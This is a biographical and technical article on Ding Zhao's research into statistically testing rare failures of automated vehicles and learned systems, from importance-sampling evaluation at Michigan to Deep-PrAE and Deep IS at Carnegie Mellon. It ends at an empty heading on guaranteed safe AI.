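# Ding Zhao: from automated-vehicle testing at Michigan to the Safe AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon

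## Ding Zhao's education, posts and honors

Ding Zhao is an associate professor of mechanical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh, where he directs the Safe AI Lab. He works on the safety of machines that act in the physical world, especially automated vehicles, in which software does some or all of the driving. He came to AI safety by measuring how often these vehicles fail in traffic. Much of the argument over whether an AI system is safe enough to use depends on a small probability that nobody has measured, and Zhao has spent most of his career working on ways to measure such probabilities. He became known for a method he developed as a doctoral student at the University of Michigan. In 2024 he co-wrote a position paper on guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches meant to provide quantitative guarantees about how AI systems will behave.

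### Education and posts

Zhao earned his bachelor's degree at Jilin University in China, according to his biography at FISITA, the international federation of automotive engineering societies, where he has sat on the executive board. The biography doesn't date the degree. He arrived in Michigan in about 2011. In the acknowledgments of his 2016 dissertation, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, he wrote that five years had passed since his flight landed in Detroit.

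Zhao received his doctorate in mechanical engineering in 2016. Huei Peng, a mechanical engineering professor, advised him and chaired his committee, which also included Henry Lam, who studies the statistics of simulation. Zhao thanked colleagues at the university's Transportation Research Institute, which had collected the driving records he used, and engineers at Ford and the parts maker Denso. His doctoral work was thus more closely tied to the car industry and its test data than to the computer science departments where most AI research happens.

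"I have been working on self-driving cars for 17 years," Zhao said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Safe AI for Safe Streets* in October 2024, which would put the start around 2007, before his time at Michigan. The same article credits him with nearly a decade of work on AI for self-driving cars. The two figures could both be right if he spent the earlier years on more conventional vehicle engineering.

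After his doctorate, Zhao stayed at Michigan as an assistant research scientist. MIT Technology Review's short profile *Ding Zhao* (2021) calls this period a postdoc and dates his work on "traffic primitives" to it. This machine-learning method finds recurring driving scenarios in long recordings without a person labeling them first. Zhao also did research at Mcity, the university's test site for connected and automated vehicles.

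He joined CMU as an assistant professor in the fall of 2018 and was leading the Safe AI Lab by the time his department profiled him in Carnegie Mellon University's *meche newletter 2020* (2020). From 2022 to 2023 he was also a visiting researcher with Google's robotics team. His biography on CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled physical systems, lists the host as Google DeepMind, while his FISITA biography lists Google Brain. Google merged the two groups in April 2023, which probably explains the difference.

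Zhao was promoted to associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) between the 2023 winter issue of its *MechE Magazine*, which lists him as an assistant professor, and a university article of October 2024, which lists the new title. As of July 2026, the CMU Robotics Institute listed him as courtesy faculty, an affiliation for professors from other departments, with mechanical engineering as his home department. The CMU Safe AI Lab's website also lists ties to the Computer Science Department, the CyLab Security & Privacy Institute and the Wilton E. Scott Institute for Energy Innovation, as well as the title of Dean's Early Career Fellow, a distinction conferred by CMU's College of Engineering.

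### Honors

Three of Zhao's honors have firm dates and are documented outside his own biographies, and two of them came in 2021. MIT Technology Review put him on its 35 under 35 list for China for finding faster and more trustworthy ways to evaluate automated driving. The magazine wrote that his dissertation "was considered the first evaluation method" to test automated vehicles with statistical rigor, but did not say who considered it the first.

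The other was a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine. NSF gives these grants to junior faculty it expects to lead in research and teaching. Brewer (2021) announced the awards to Zhao and three College of Engineering colleagues that May in *NSF 2021 CAREER College of Engineering Awardees Named*. Zhao's grant ran from June 2021 to May 2026 and funded work on evaluating AI systems whose failures are rare and serious. In 2022 the college gave him its George Tallman Ladd Research Award; the department's magazine reported the award but gave no reason for it.

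Zhao lists the IEEE George N. Saridis Best Transactions Paper Award in his biographies at CPS-VO and on the lab's website, but neither gives a year or the title of a paper. The award goes each year to the best research and survey papers published in the previous three calendar years in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*, a leading journal on vehicle and traffic technology. IEEE ITSS's official list of winners, *2014-2020 George N. Saridis Best Transactions Paper Award Recipients*, does not include him. That list shows the same two papers for 2018 and 2019, so one year's real winners may be missing. Still, a date after 2020 looks more likely, because his FISITA biography includes both of the 2021 honors but not this one.

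Zhao's biographies are also the source for his two teaching awards. One is the Struminger Teaching Award, which is presumably the same as, or closely related to, CMU's Donald L. and Rhonda Struminger Teaching Fellowship. That fellowship supports innovation in the classroom, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *MechE Magazine* (2025). The other is a Provost's Inclusive Teaching Fellows Award, which is listed on the lab's website. The biographies give no years for his remaining prizes, which are a Ford University Collaboration Award, a Qualcomm Innovation Award, a Carnegie-Bosch Research Award, and fellowships from Adobe, Bosch and Toyota.

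### Why crashes are hard to count

Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people every year in the United States alone, yet almost every mile they drive passes without incident. Automated vehicles have to beat that record, and this difficulty shaped Zhao's research.

Zhao set out the figures for 2013. Americans drove 2.99 trillion miles that year and had 5.7 million crashes that reached the police, of which 30,057 were fatal. That works out at one police-reported crash for every 530,000 miles or so, and one fatal crash for every 99 million, a little more than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A typical licensed driver covers about 14,000 miles a year. At that pace it takes 38 years to accumulate the miles that go with one police-reported crash and roughly 7,000 years for a fatal one. (These are crashes per mile of all traffic. Since many crashes involve two or more vehicles, an individual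 driver will be in one somewhat more often than this.)

Engineers call an outcome like this a rare event, meaning one so improbable that ordinary trials seldom produce it. The obvious way to test an automated vehicle is to put it into everyday use, which researchers call a naturalistic field operational test. Volunteers or test engineers drive the vehicles normally on public roads while instruments record everything. Before automated vehicles, the same kind of study recorded ordinary drivers in instrumented cars on public roads. Zhao's work draws heavily on such records, known as naturalistic driving data.

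These studies covered few miles relative to how rarely crashes happen. Michigan's Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems project put 108 drivers into 16 sedans and recorded 213,309 miles. At the national average rate, that distance would yield less than half of one police-reported crash. Google's driverless cars had logged about 1.3 million miles by December 2015, a distance over which an average human fleet would have two or three such crashes. The Safety Pilot Model Deployment followed about 2,800 vehicles around Ann Arbor for more than 34 million miles, a third of the average distance per fatal crash. Field tests are also expensive. Zhao cited an estimate that each one costs at least $10 million.

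How many miles would be enough? Suppose that each mile carries the same small probability *p* of a crash, whatever happened on the miles before. After *n* miles the natural estimate of *p* is the number of crashes divided by *n*. The typical error of that estimate, as a fraction of *p* itself, is about

1 / √(*np*)

The expected number of crashes is *np*, so the precision of the estimate depends on how many crashes have occurred, and the safe miles between them add almost nothing. Reducing the typical error to 10% takes about 100 crashes. A car that drives as well as the average American would have to travel 53 million miles to have that many police-reported crashes, and nearly 10 billion to have that many fatal ones. Halving the error would take four times the distance.

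A maker might settle for less and try to show only that its car is no worse than human drivers. In the most favorable case, the car has no fatal crashes during the test. If *p* is the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a car with the same fatal-crash rate as human drivers, that chance falls to 5% after about 3/*p* miles, or close to 300 million. The maker would need that many miles without a fatal crash to say, with the usual 95% confidence, that its car is better than average. A hundred cars each driving 14,000 miles a year would take more than two centuries. Strictly speaking, the result would apply only to the software used for those miles, so an update halfway through would put the result in doubt.

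Computer simulation removes the danger and most of the expense of road testing, but plain Monte Carlo simulation is still a slow way to estimate the probability of a rare accident. It runs many random trials and counts the outcomes. For an automated vehicle, each trial might be an encounter with another car that changes lanes in front of it. The program draws the other car's speed and distance at random from what human drivers do, simulates the next few seconds, and records whether the two collide. A computer can run many encounters at once, but the formula for the error is the same as on the road. If the simulated traffic is as safe as real traffic, nearly all of the trials end without a collision, so the computer spends most of its time simulating uneventful driving. MIT Technology Review also explained, in describing Zhao's prize, that because accidents are so rare, plain Monte Carlo simulation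 takes a long time and its results still lack statistical significance.

Unlike road tests, simulation also depends on a model of the other drivers. A simulated crash rate can only be as accurate as that model, and the least data is available for modeling dangerous encounters.

Zhao reviewed other ways to test a car. Regulators and consumer groups mostly relied on a fixed set of maneuvers, such as braking behind a slowing target, with a pass mark for each. That works for a simple machine, but the maker of a car that runs on software can tune it to do well on the published maneuvers while paying less attention to its behavior elsewhere. Zhao said that automated vehicles can "cheat" in this way. A second approach looks for the worst situation a vehicle could face. It is good at exposing weaknesses but does not measure how often a car will encounter them. Zhao also thought it impractical for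 a company's release team or a government agency to check every line of code, noting that a high-end car might carry 100 million lines, against 6.5 million for a Boeing 787.

Zhao limited his dissertation to vehicles at levels 3 to 5 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' automation scale. The scale runs from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the system can drive in all conditions. Up to level 2, a human driver monitors the surroundings. From level 3 the system does, though at level 3 a person must still be ready to take over. Zhao chose the word "automated" over "autonomous" because he considered it more accurate and more widely adopted.

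The rarity of dangerous events makes automated vehicles harder to design as well as to test. In a profile that Carnegie Mellon University published after his arrival, Zhao said that machine-learning systems learn from data, and that the most important data for them is "in the corner of the gigantic data set". A system trained on ordinary driving sees very few near-disasters, so it may well be weakest in the situations where mistakes do the most harm, which ordinary tests will also miss. Zhao also said that it is hard to describe the conditions a vehicle has to handle. Drivers text and daydream, pedestrians cross where they should not, and no two encounters are quite alike.

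"Safety is the ticket to enter the world; without safety, AI can go nowhere," he said in the same profile. He added that companies were spending some $100 billion on automated vehicles, but no country yet had official safety regulation for them. Cars suited him as a research subject because the public expects so much of them, but he saw the same problem in other fields. In an older biography, Carnegie Mellon University's *Ding Zhao*, he described his research as estimating and predicting rare failures in "intelligent physical systems", and his NSF proposal named medical treatment, along with driving, as a field where a very low failure rate is both necessary and hard to demonstrate.

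Because precision depends on the number of crashes, Zhao's dissertation proposed making crashes more common in testing and then working back from the artificial crash rate to the real one.

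## Accelerated evaluation of automated vehicles at Michigan

Zhao called this way of testing accelerated evaluation. He developed it at Michigan with Huei Peng, Henry Lam and David LeBlanc, a researcher at the Transportation Research Institute who sat on his doctoral committee.

His first version left out the most common and least eventful behavior of the car in front. It produced dangerous encounters and could compare designs, but it could not rigorously convert the results into a crash rate for a new vehicle. The later versions solved this with importance sampling, which analysts in finance, insurance and telecommunications already used to study rare losses and failures.

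### Sampling dangerous traffic

The method starts with naturalistic driving data. Researchers choose one kind of encounter, such as a car cutting in, and fit probability distributions to what human drivers do in it. They then shift those distributions so that short gaps and hard braking occur far more often, and simulate how the automated vehicle responds to cases drawn from the shifted distributions. Finally, they weight each crash to undo the shift. If a certain kind of cut-in is 1,000 times as frequent in the tests as in real traffic, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash.

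In symbols, let *p* be the real probability density of a case and *p̃* its density in the altered test. The weight, or likelihood ratio, is *L* = *p*/*p̃*. After *n* simulated cases *X*₁ to *X*ₙ drawn from *p̃*, the estimated crash probability is

(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*X*ᵢ) · 1{crash}

The last term equals 1 if case *i* ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. On average the estimate equals the true probability, because the *p̃* used for sampling cancels the *p̃* in the weight. This holds for any *p̃* that gives a nonzero probability to every case that could end in a crash. The choice of *p̃* determines how many cases the estimate needs.

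For example, suppose *X* follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a crash happens whenever *X* is 4 or more. The probability of a crash is about 3.2 in 100,000. Plain Monte Carlo simulation needs about 3.2 million trials to estimate it with a typical error of 10%.

If the samples are drawn instead from a normal distribution centered on 4, about half of them are crashes, and each crash gets the weight *e*^(8 − 4*x*), which is about 1 in 3,000 at *x* = 4 and 1 in 160,000 at *x* = 5. The variance of one weighted draw is about 4.5 times the square of the probability being estimated, so a 10% error takes about 450 draws, 7,000 times fewer than with the original distribution.

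Shifting the samples further, to center on 8, makes nearly every draw a crash, but the same precision then takes about 1.1 million draws. Most of the real crash probability lies just above 4, where a distribution centered on 8 seldom produces a value. The best test traffic therefore contains the crashes that are most likely to happen in reality, even if more dangerous traffic would produce more crashes.

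### The lane-change study

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, applied the method to one type of accident, in which a human driver cuts in front of an automated vehicle, which then hits the car from behind. Their data came from 98 sedans in the Safety Pilot project, each with a camera system that measured the distance to the car in front and tracked the lane markings. The sedans recorded 403,581 lane changes by other drivers. The researchers built their model from the 173,692 in which the gap was closing because the sedan was faster than the other car.

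Three variables describe each cut-in: the other car's speed, the gap when it crosses the lane marking, and the time to collision, meaning the seconds until impact if neither car changes speed. The team used the recorded speed distribution directly, with its separate peaks for local roads and highways. They modeled the other two variables by their reciprocals, so that the dangerous cases fell in the upper tail. They fitted a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail, to the inverse gap, and an exponential distribution to the inverse time to collision, with a mean that fell as speed rose. Gap and time to collision were almost unrelated at a given speed, so the program could draw them separately and calculate the automated vehicle's speed from the three values.

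The simulated vehicle was simple, with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set time gap to the car ahead, and an automatic emergency brake modeled on the one in a 2011 Volvo V60. The researchers warned that their brake model might not represent the real system well. Zhao aimed his dissertation at vehicles that do all the driving, but this one was closer to a car with driver assistance.

The team chose the altered distributions with the cross-entropy method, an iterative search. The ideal choice would be the real distribution restricted to cases that end in a crash, because every sample would then have the same weight and a single run would give the exact crash probability. But constructing that distribution requires already knowing the probability. The search therefore looks for the closest approximation among exponential distributions with adjustable means. It simulates a small batch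 of lane changes, sets each mean to the average value among the crashes, weighted by likelihood ratio, and draws the next batch from the new distributions. The team used batches of 100 lane changes for near misses and 500 for crashes, with separate searches for low, medium and high speeds.

The results made physical sense. The researchers defined a conflict as the automated vehicle entering the zone from 4 feet ahead of the other car's bumper to 30 feet behind its rear. For conflicts, the search shortened the gaps and barely changed the time to collision. For crashes, it shortened the time to collision and barely changed the gaps, because the emergency brake responds to time to collision.

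Zhao and colleagues ran plain and accelerated simulations until each estimate was within 20% at an 80% confidence level, and both methods converged on the same rates. They plotted the rates without stating them, but the number of plain runs required implies about 0.7% for conflicts and about 7 crashes per million closing lane changes. To estimate injuries, they weighted each crash by the probability that it would cause at least a moderate injury, which rises with impact speed. The injury rate can't be inferred as directly from the number of runs, because each crash counts as only a fraction of an injury.

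Since the sedans met one closing lane change every 7.64 miles, the implied crash rate is about one per 1.1 million miles. American drivers have between 240,000 and 610,000 reported lane-change crashes a year, or roughly one for every 5 to 12 million miles of traffic. The simulated vehicle appears to have crashed several times as often. The comparison is rough because many minor crashes go unreported, and because the simulated driver who cuts in holds a constant speed regardless of what happens behind. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat the simulated rate as a forecast for a real car.

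The method sped up testing by 2,000 to 20,000 times, but only part of this came from importance sampling. Estimating the conflict rate took 5,900 plain simulations but only 364 accelerated ones, about 16 times fewer. The rest of the 2,770-fold speedup for conflicts came from skipping the miles between lane changes, since a simulated cut-in covers only about 240 feet. The researchers acknowledged both sources and noted that importance sampling helps more for rarer events, which is why the speedups for crashes and injuries were larger.

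### Following another car

Car-following is harder to model than a cut-in because the driver in front keeps adjusting speed, whereas a cut-in needs only one random draw, at the moment the other driver crosses the line. For *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016), Zhao, Huang and colleagues used 163,332 stretches of car-following from the same project, each longer than 50 seconds. They modeled the lead car's acceleration at each step as a function of its previous acceleration and speed, plus normally distributed random variation.

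The researchers first tried making the lead car more erratic, but the estimated crash rate had not settled after a million simulations. Random swings mostly cancel out, and the automated vehicle could easily follow them. The team then calculated the most probable sequence of accelerations that would cause a crash at a given moment and biased each step toward it. They also varied the target moment at random, since a crash could happen at any time. In a typical crash from these tests, the lead car speeds up, the automated vehicle accelerates to close the gap, and the lead car brakes hard just as the automated vehicle overshoots. The researchers noted that the standard European tests of emergency braking did not include this maneuver.

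| Scenario and event | Plain simulation | Accelerated simulation | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane change, conflict | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 |
| Lane change, crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 |
| Lane change, injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 |
| Car-following, conflict | 1.07 million runs | 3,260 runs | 328 |
| Car-following, crash | 430 million runs | 3,840 runs | 112,000 |
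| Car-following, injury | 420 million runs | 3,100 runs | 135,000 |

The lane-change ratios compare miles, including the uneventful ones that the simulation skips. The car-following ratios compare numbers of simulated runs, so they reflect only the effect of importance sampling.

### The Mcity white paper

The best-known figure for the method, a speedup of 300 to 100,000 times, comes from the car-following results for conflicts and crashes, rounded down. Zhao and Peng (2017) brought it to a wider audience in *From the Lab to the Street*, a white paper for Mcity. They compared the method to corrosion testing, in which carmakers drive cars through troughs of salt and mud instead of leaving them outside for ten years. They wrote that 1,000 test miles could stand in for 300,000 to 100 million miles of real driving. In the studies, however, the "real" driving was also simulated, using the same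 driver model.

The white paper also stated that showing with 80% confidence that automated vehicles are 90% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles. Michigan Engineering's *Advancing road-readiness testing of self-driving cars*, the university's announcement, repeated the claim. Neither gives a source, but the figure matches one in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND. There, 11 billion miles is the distance needed to show with 95% confidence that a car's fatality rate is 20% below that of human drivers. The calculation assumes 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement if it is real. The white paper's 80% confidence is probably this power figure, mislabeled, but that leaves its 90% unexplained.

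The mix-up changes the answer considerably, because a large improvement takes fewer miles to detect than a small one. By RAND's formula, driving about 1.5 billion miles without a death would show with 80% confidence that a car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. Such estimates also depend on the statistical method. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticized RAND, the driver-assistance company Mobileye and Volvo for using a normal approximation that becomes inaccurate when crashes are few.

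Another figure in the white paper is wrong. According to the paper, a test car driving 600 miles a day would reach 100 million miles in a little over nine years. It would reach only 2 million, which is the number in Michigan Engineering's version. Neither error affects the method, but the 11-billion-mile claim should not be quoted as it stands.

### From hand-picked scenarios to traffic primitives

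In both studies, people decided in advance what counted as a lane change or a stretch of car-following, and wrote rules to find examples in the recordings. This approach becomes laborious when a vehicle must handle hundreds of kinds of encounter, and it can only find situations that somebody has thought of.

In later work at Michigan on traffic primitives, Zhao addressed this problem by having a program find the scenarios. He applied the method to the Safety Pilot data, and MIT Technology Review described it as the first unsupervised way to extract driving scenarios from that dataset. The method complements accelerated evaluation, which requires a list of scenarios before it can estimate the risk in each. But a program that finds common patterns will not necessarily find the rare ones that matter most for safety.

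### Limits of the method

Zhao and Peng had covered two scenarios, cut-ins and car-following, which account for only part of a vehicle's total crash rate. They planned to add left turns, crossing traffic and oncoming cars, along with pedestrians, cyclists and single-vehicle crashes. They also listed snow and fog that confuse sensors, gestures from other drivers, and people who run red lights among the problems that remained.

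Zhao also assumed in these tests that the vehicle's sensors and controls worked perfectly, that human drivers would treat it like any other car, and that only the first impact mattered. The first assumption is the most serious, because seeing and interpreting the road is one of the hardest parts of automated driving, and good brakes can't prevent a crash with a truck the car hasn't detected.

The most serious limit is the model of human drivers. Agreement between the accelerated and plain simulations confirms that the weights are right, but not that real drivers behave as the model assumes, because both simulations share the model. Small errors matter a great deal in the tail of a distribution. In the example above, a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1 would make a crash more than four times as likely, a difference that would be hard to see in everyday driving data. The car-following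 model is especially vulnerable because it uses a normal distribution for human variation, and the fitting procedure gave less weight to outliers, which is probably where emergency braking would appear. The search can also miss a whole way of crashing and produce an estimate that is too low without any warning, a problem Zhao took up later at Carnegie Mellon.

### Reception and later practice

Zhao and colleagues claimed that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to use importance sampling and the cross-entropy method to create test scenarios for automated vehicles and estimate their safety. Using these methods was their real contribution, because it made crash rates practical to estimate in simulation while keeping a known margin of statistical error. Their claim is more plausible than the one in MIT Technology Review, that people considered this the first statistically rigorous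 way to test automated vehicles. That claim is too broad, since other researchers had already run Monte Carlo simulations based on naturalistic driving data, including one study with 1.5 million potential collisions.

The magazine also wrote that the evaluation methods became part of the industry's testing protocol, but it named no protocol or company that had adopted them. Mcity's page on *Development of Evaluation Approaches and the Certificate System for AVs*, a project that LeBlanc, Lam and Zhao led, lists test scenarios and estimates of the safety effects in Ann Arbor as outcomes but does not mention adoption by industry. The white paper presented the procedure as needing more research.

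The influence on other researchers is easier to document. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) also used importance sampling to estimate accident rates, in simulated traffic that mixes ordinary driving with hostile maneuvers. *Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Deep-Learning-Based Heterogeneous Driver Models* (2023) credited Zhao's approach with getting the same results from fewer scenarios. It also cited later work by Huang and colleagues that fits the tails of driving data more accurately, which is directly relevant to the weakness of the driver models. Mcity itself proposed a two-part assessment in 2024. A "driver licensing test" checks basic maneuvers, and a "driving intelligence test" exposes the vehicle to risky traffic and estimates how often it would crash.

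Researchers still use fixed scenarios. *Development of Test Cases for Automated Vehicle Driving Safety Assessment*, from late 2024, started with 648 simulated lane changes near expressway exits and kept the 68 most useful as test cases. Such a list is practical for a test track, but passing it does not show how often a vehicle would crash.

The biggest change since Zhao's dissertation is that some companies have now driven enough miles to measure crash and injury rates directly in real traffic. By early 2025 Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless car project, had driven more than 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and it reported fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% improvement takes about 65 million miles for reported crashes and 161 million for injuries, and that larger improvements take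 fewer miles. Deaths are still too rare for a comparison that precise. Companies can collect this much mileage only after putting the cars on the road, so before release developers still have to estimate the risk from simulation and limited testing.

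## Bounding the failure rate of learned systems at Carnegie Mellon

The vehicles that Zhao tested at Michigan ran on equations, which his team could use to calculate how a crash was most likely to happen. Engineers can't do this with neural networks. They can test a learned driving system in any traffic they like, but they can't work out from its internal numbers which traffic will make it fail. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, call such a system a black box. Its logic is unknown or too complicated to analyze, but testers know the probability distribution of its inputs and can change that distribution.

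Importance sampling is risky in this setting because it can miss an entire way of failing and give a failure rate that is far too low, with no warning sign in the results. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, which Zhao co-wrote with Henry Lam and six others and presented at a 2021 conference.

### How a test can miss most of the risk

In the earlier example, *X* follows the standard normal distribution and a crash happens whenever *X* is 4 or more. If the vehicle also crashes whenever *X* is −3 or less, the true crash probability rises to about 0.0014, nearly all of it from the new region. A tester who knows only about the first region and samples around 4 will still report about 0.00003, although the true probability is about 44 times higher.

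The formula is still correct on average. A draw from a bell curve centered on 4 lands at −3 or below about once in 780 billion tries, and it would have a weight of at least 485 million, enough to raise the average to the correct value. Nobody runs enough tests to see such a draw. Testers normally judge an estimate by how much the weighted results vary, and here they vary no more than before. After 450 draws, the tester would report 0.00003 with a typical error of 10%.

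Arief and colleagues proved a general version of this. As the crash regions move further from the average, the real error of the estimate grows exponentially, while the error a tester would calculate from the samples very probably stays modest. The cross-entropy method can have this problem because it builds each new distribution from the crashes it has already found. Adaptive multilevel splitting, another common technique, can have it too. It approaches the rare event through a series of less extreme ones.

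The team tried both methods on an artificial problem with two variables and two separate ways of failing, for which they could compute the true probability of failure. At one setting it was 4 in 10²⁴. A cross-entropy search limited to a single bell curve gave an answer about 50% too low, yet its estimated error was below 5% at most settings. Splitting was 30% to 40% too low. Cross-entropy with two bell curves did well, but with a real black box the tester would not know that two were needed.

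### Deep-PrAE

Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE) is a method for finding a number that the failure rate is unlikely to exceed, rather than estimating the rate itself.

It starts by collecting a first batch of cases, running each through the simulator and recording whether it ends in a crash. Any sampling method will do, including a cross-entropy search that would give a wrong answer if used alone. It helps if many of the cases are crashes or near-crashes.

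A neural network then learns to predict whether a case will end in a crash. An ordinary classifier makes mistakes in both directions, and a region it wrongly labels safe might contain most of the risk. Deep-PrAE therefore requires a classifier that errs only by labeling safe cases as dangerous. To get one, the researchers assume that if a case ends in a crash, so does every case at least as extreme in all of its variables, a property they call orthogonal monotonicity.

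Suppose tests vary only in how hard the car in front brakes and for how long. If the automated vehicle copes with a certain braking force for three seconds, then under this assumption it also copes with any braking that is both gentler and shorter. Each safe test therefore shows that a rectangle of cases is safe. The method sets the classifier's threshold so that every case classified as safe lies inside these rectangles. The cases classified as dangerous then include all the real crashes, along with some harmless cases.

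Next comes a search for the dominating points, each of which is the most probable way to fail within one region. For normally distributed inputs, the program looks in the dangerous area for the case *x* with the smallest value of

(*x* − *λ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *λ*)

Here *λ* is the average case and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each variable varies and how the variables move together. The formula measures distance from the average, adjusted for this variation. The program finds the closest point, draws a plane through it, sets aside everything beyond the plane, and searches what is left. It stops when no dangerous cases remain. In the example above, it would find −3 first and then 4. The researchers used a type of network whose boundary consists of flat pieces so that standard optimization software could do the search.

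The program then draws new cases from a mixture of bell curves, one centered on each dominating point, and weights each case by its likelihood ratio. In the two-region example, an even mixture around −3 and 4 estimates the probability with a typical error of 10% in about 740 draws.

Finally, the method adds up the weights of the cases that the classifier labels dangerous and divides by the number of draws. This stage needs no more driving simulations because the classifier replaces the simulator. Since the classifier's dangerous area contains the true dangerous area, the result is an estimate of an upper bound on the crash probability. A similar procedure produces a lower bound by counting only cases at least as extreme as a known crash.

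The guarantee is statistical. Testers choose a tolerance and a confidence level, and the confidence level limits the chance that the reported figure falls below the true rate by more than the tolerance. As failures become rarer, the number of second-stage draws that Deep-PrAE needs grows as a power of the logarithm of 1/*p*, much more slowly than the number of plain simulations. The bound remains valid if the network is badly trained, but it is looser.

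All of this assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution, or another whose tails fall off quickly. The Pareto distribution that Zhao had used for gaps at Michigan has heavier tails, so testers would first have to rescale that variable. The method also assumes monotonicity, which is harder to accept. If the car in front brakes harder early on, both cars end up slower, which can make its later braking less dangerous. Arief and colleagues described their own driving example as only close to monotone. For tasks that are not, they suggested learning a transformation of the variables that would make them monotone, but they did not build one.

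### The driving experiment

The experiment simulated an automated vehicle following a human driver for 60 seconds. The human's throttle changed by a random, normally distributed amount every four seconds, which gave 15 variables. The Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used set of equations for keeping a safe distance, controlled the automated vehicle. The test therefore treated a known system as a black box, and only the testing method used a neural network. To make crashes rarer, the researchers raised the limit on the vehicle's braking, for instance from 2 to 4 meters per second squared. A real car can brake much harder than either limit in an emergency.

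With 10,000 samples, plain Monte Carlo simulation did not produce a single crash. Single-curve cross-entropy and splitting gave stable estimates of the crash rate that looked plausible. Cross-entropy with 64 bell curves and a variant of Deep-PrAE that used the real outcome of each second-stage case gave higher estimates. Because these higher estimates could also have been too low, the researchers concluded that the first two methods had underestimated the rate. The conclusion is reasonable but indirect, because nobody knew the true rate. For the same reason, the experiment couldn't confirm that Deep-PrAE's bounds contained the true rate.

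The comparison also included a simpler version without the network, which treats every case outside the cleared rectangles as dangerous. The edge of that area is so jagged that the search found 5,644 dominating points at one setting, compared with 42 for Deep-PrAE. The simpler version took four times as long to search, and its results had about three times the relative error.

According to the paper, Deep-PrAE could check in about 400 seconds whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million, while plain simulation would take 3.7 months. The 400 seconds is the time to obtain a bound and the 3.7 months is the time to obtain an estimate, so the two aren't quite comparable. To check monotonicity, the researchers plotted pairs of variables drawn from 5 of the 15. The plots looked right, but most combinations were not examined.

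### Testing a vehicle's perception

An upper bound helps someone decide whether a system is safe enough, but it is less useful to an engineer choosing between two image classifiers with similar error rates, because either bound may be many times too high. Zhao's group took up this problem in 2022. In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues introduced Deep IS, which kept the network and the dominating points but dropped the deliberate bias toward danger. It also went back to running the real system on every second-stage case.

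They tested it on MicronNet, a traffic-sign classifier that is 98.7% accurate on a standard set of German road signs. They added random noise to each pixel of images the classifier had labeled correctly, and estimated how often the noise would cause an error. Each 32-by-32-pixel image has 1,024 variables, compared with 15 in the driving experiment.

In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, a longer version of the study, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) added a driving test in which one car cuts in ahead of the automated vehicle while another follows close behind. They also tried to tighten the Deep-PrAE bound by collecting the first-stage cases in batches, each centered on the dominating points found so far.

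| Test | Method | Samples needed | Result as a multiple of the true rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut-in with tailgater, 20% error | Plain simulation | 431,210 | 1.0 |
| | Deep IS | 178,832 | 1.01 |
| | Deep-PrAE bound | 32,044 | 5.33 |
| | Deep-PrAE bound, in batches | 40,231 | 2.49 |
| Traffic signs, 10% error | Plain simulation | 18,181,798 | 1.0 |
| | Deep IS | 418,983 | 1.02 |
| | Deep-PrAE bound | 118,370 | 14.26 |
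| | Deep-PrAE bound, in batches | 199,372 | 9.54 |

The true rates were about 2 crashes in 100,000 encounters and 2 errors in a million images. The sample counts make the bounds look somewhat better than they are, because 10% of a figure that is 14 times too high is a wide margin. Deep IS's advantage over plain simulation grew as failures became rarer. With heavier noise, it needed half as many samples. With the lightest noise, plain simulation needed 659 times as many samples as Deep IS, although the researchers calculated that plain figure instead of running the simulation.

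Deep IS gained its accuracy by accepting what Arief and colleagues acknowledged was a much weaker certificate of correctness than Deep-PrAE's. In the traffic-sign test, the researchers stopped the search for dominating points after 72 hours, when it had found 100, although they knew that many more remained. The earlier paper had warned about missing such points. The estimates were still close to the true values, but the one in the test with heavier noise was 9% too low. Random pixel noise is also a poor stand-in for the fog, dirt and stickers that obscure real signs, so the study measured how the classifier responds to one artificial disturbance rather than its failure rate on the road.

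Both of these papers credit Zhao's NSF CAREER grant, as does *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black Box Systems*, the version of Deep-PrAE in the journal *Operations Research*. In the grant's abstract, Zhao planned to develop methods for evaluating three kinds of system: deep learning systems, systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and complex systems made up of several modules. He planned to validate the methods on the sensing and decision-making of real autonomous machines. The traffic-sign work clearly belongs to the first category. None of these papers tests a complete driving system that combines several learned parts, which is the hardest of the three cases and the closest to a real automated vehicle.

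### Guaranteed safe AI

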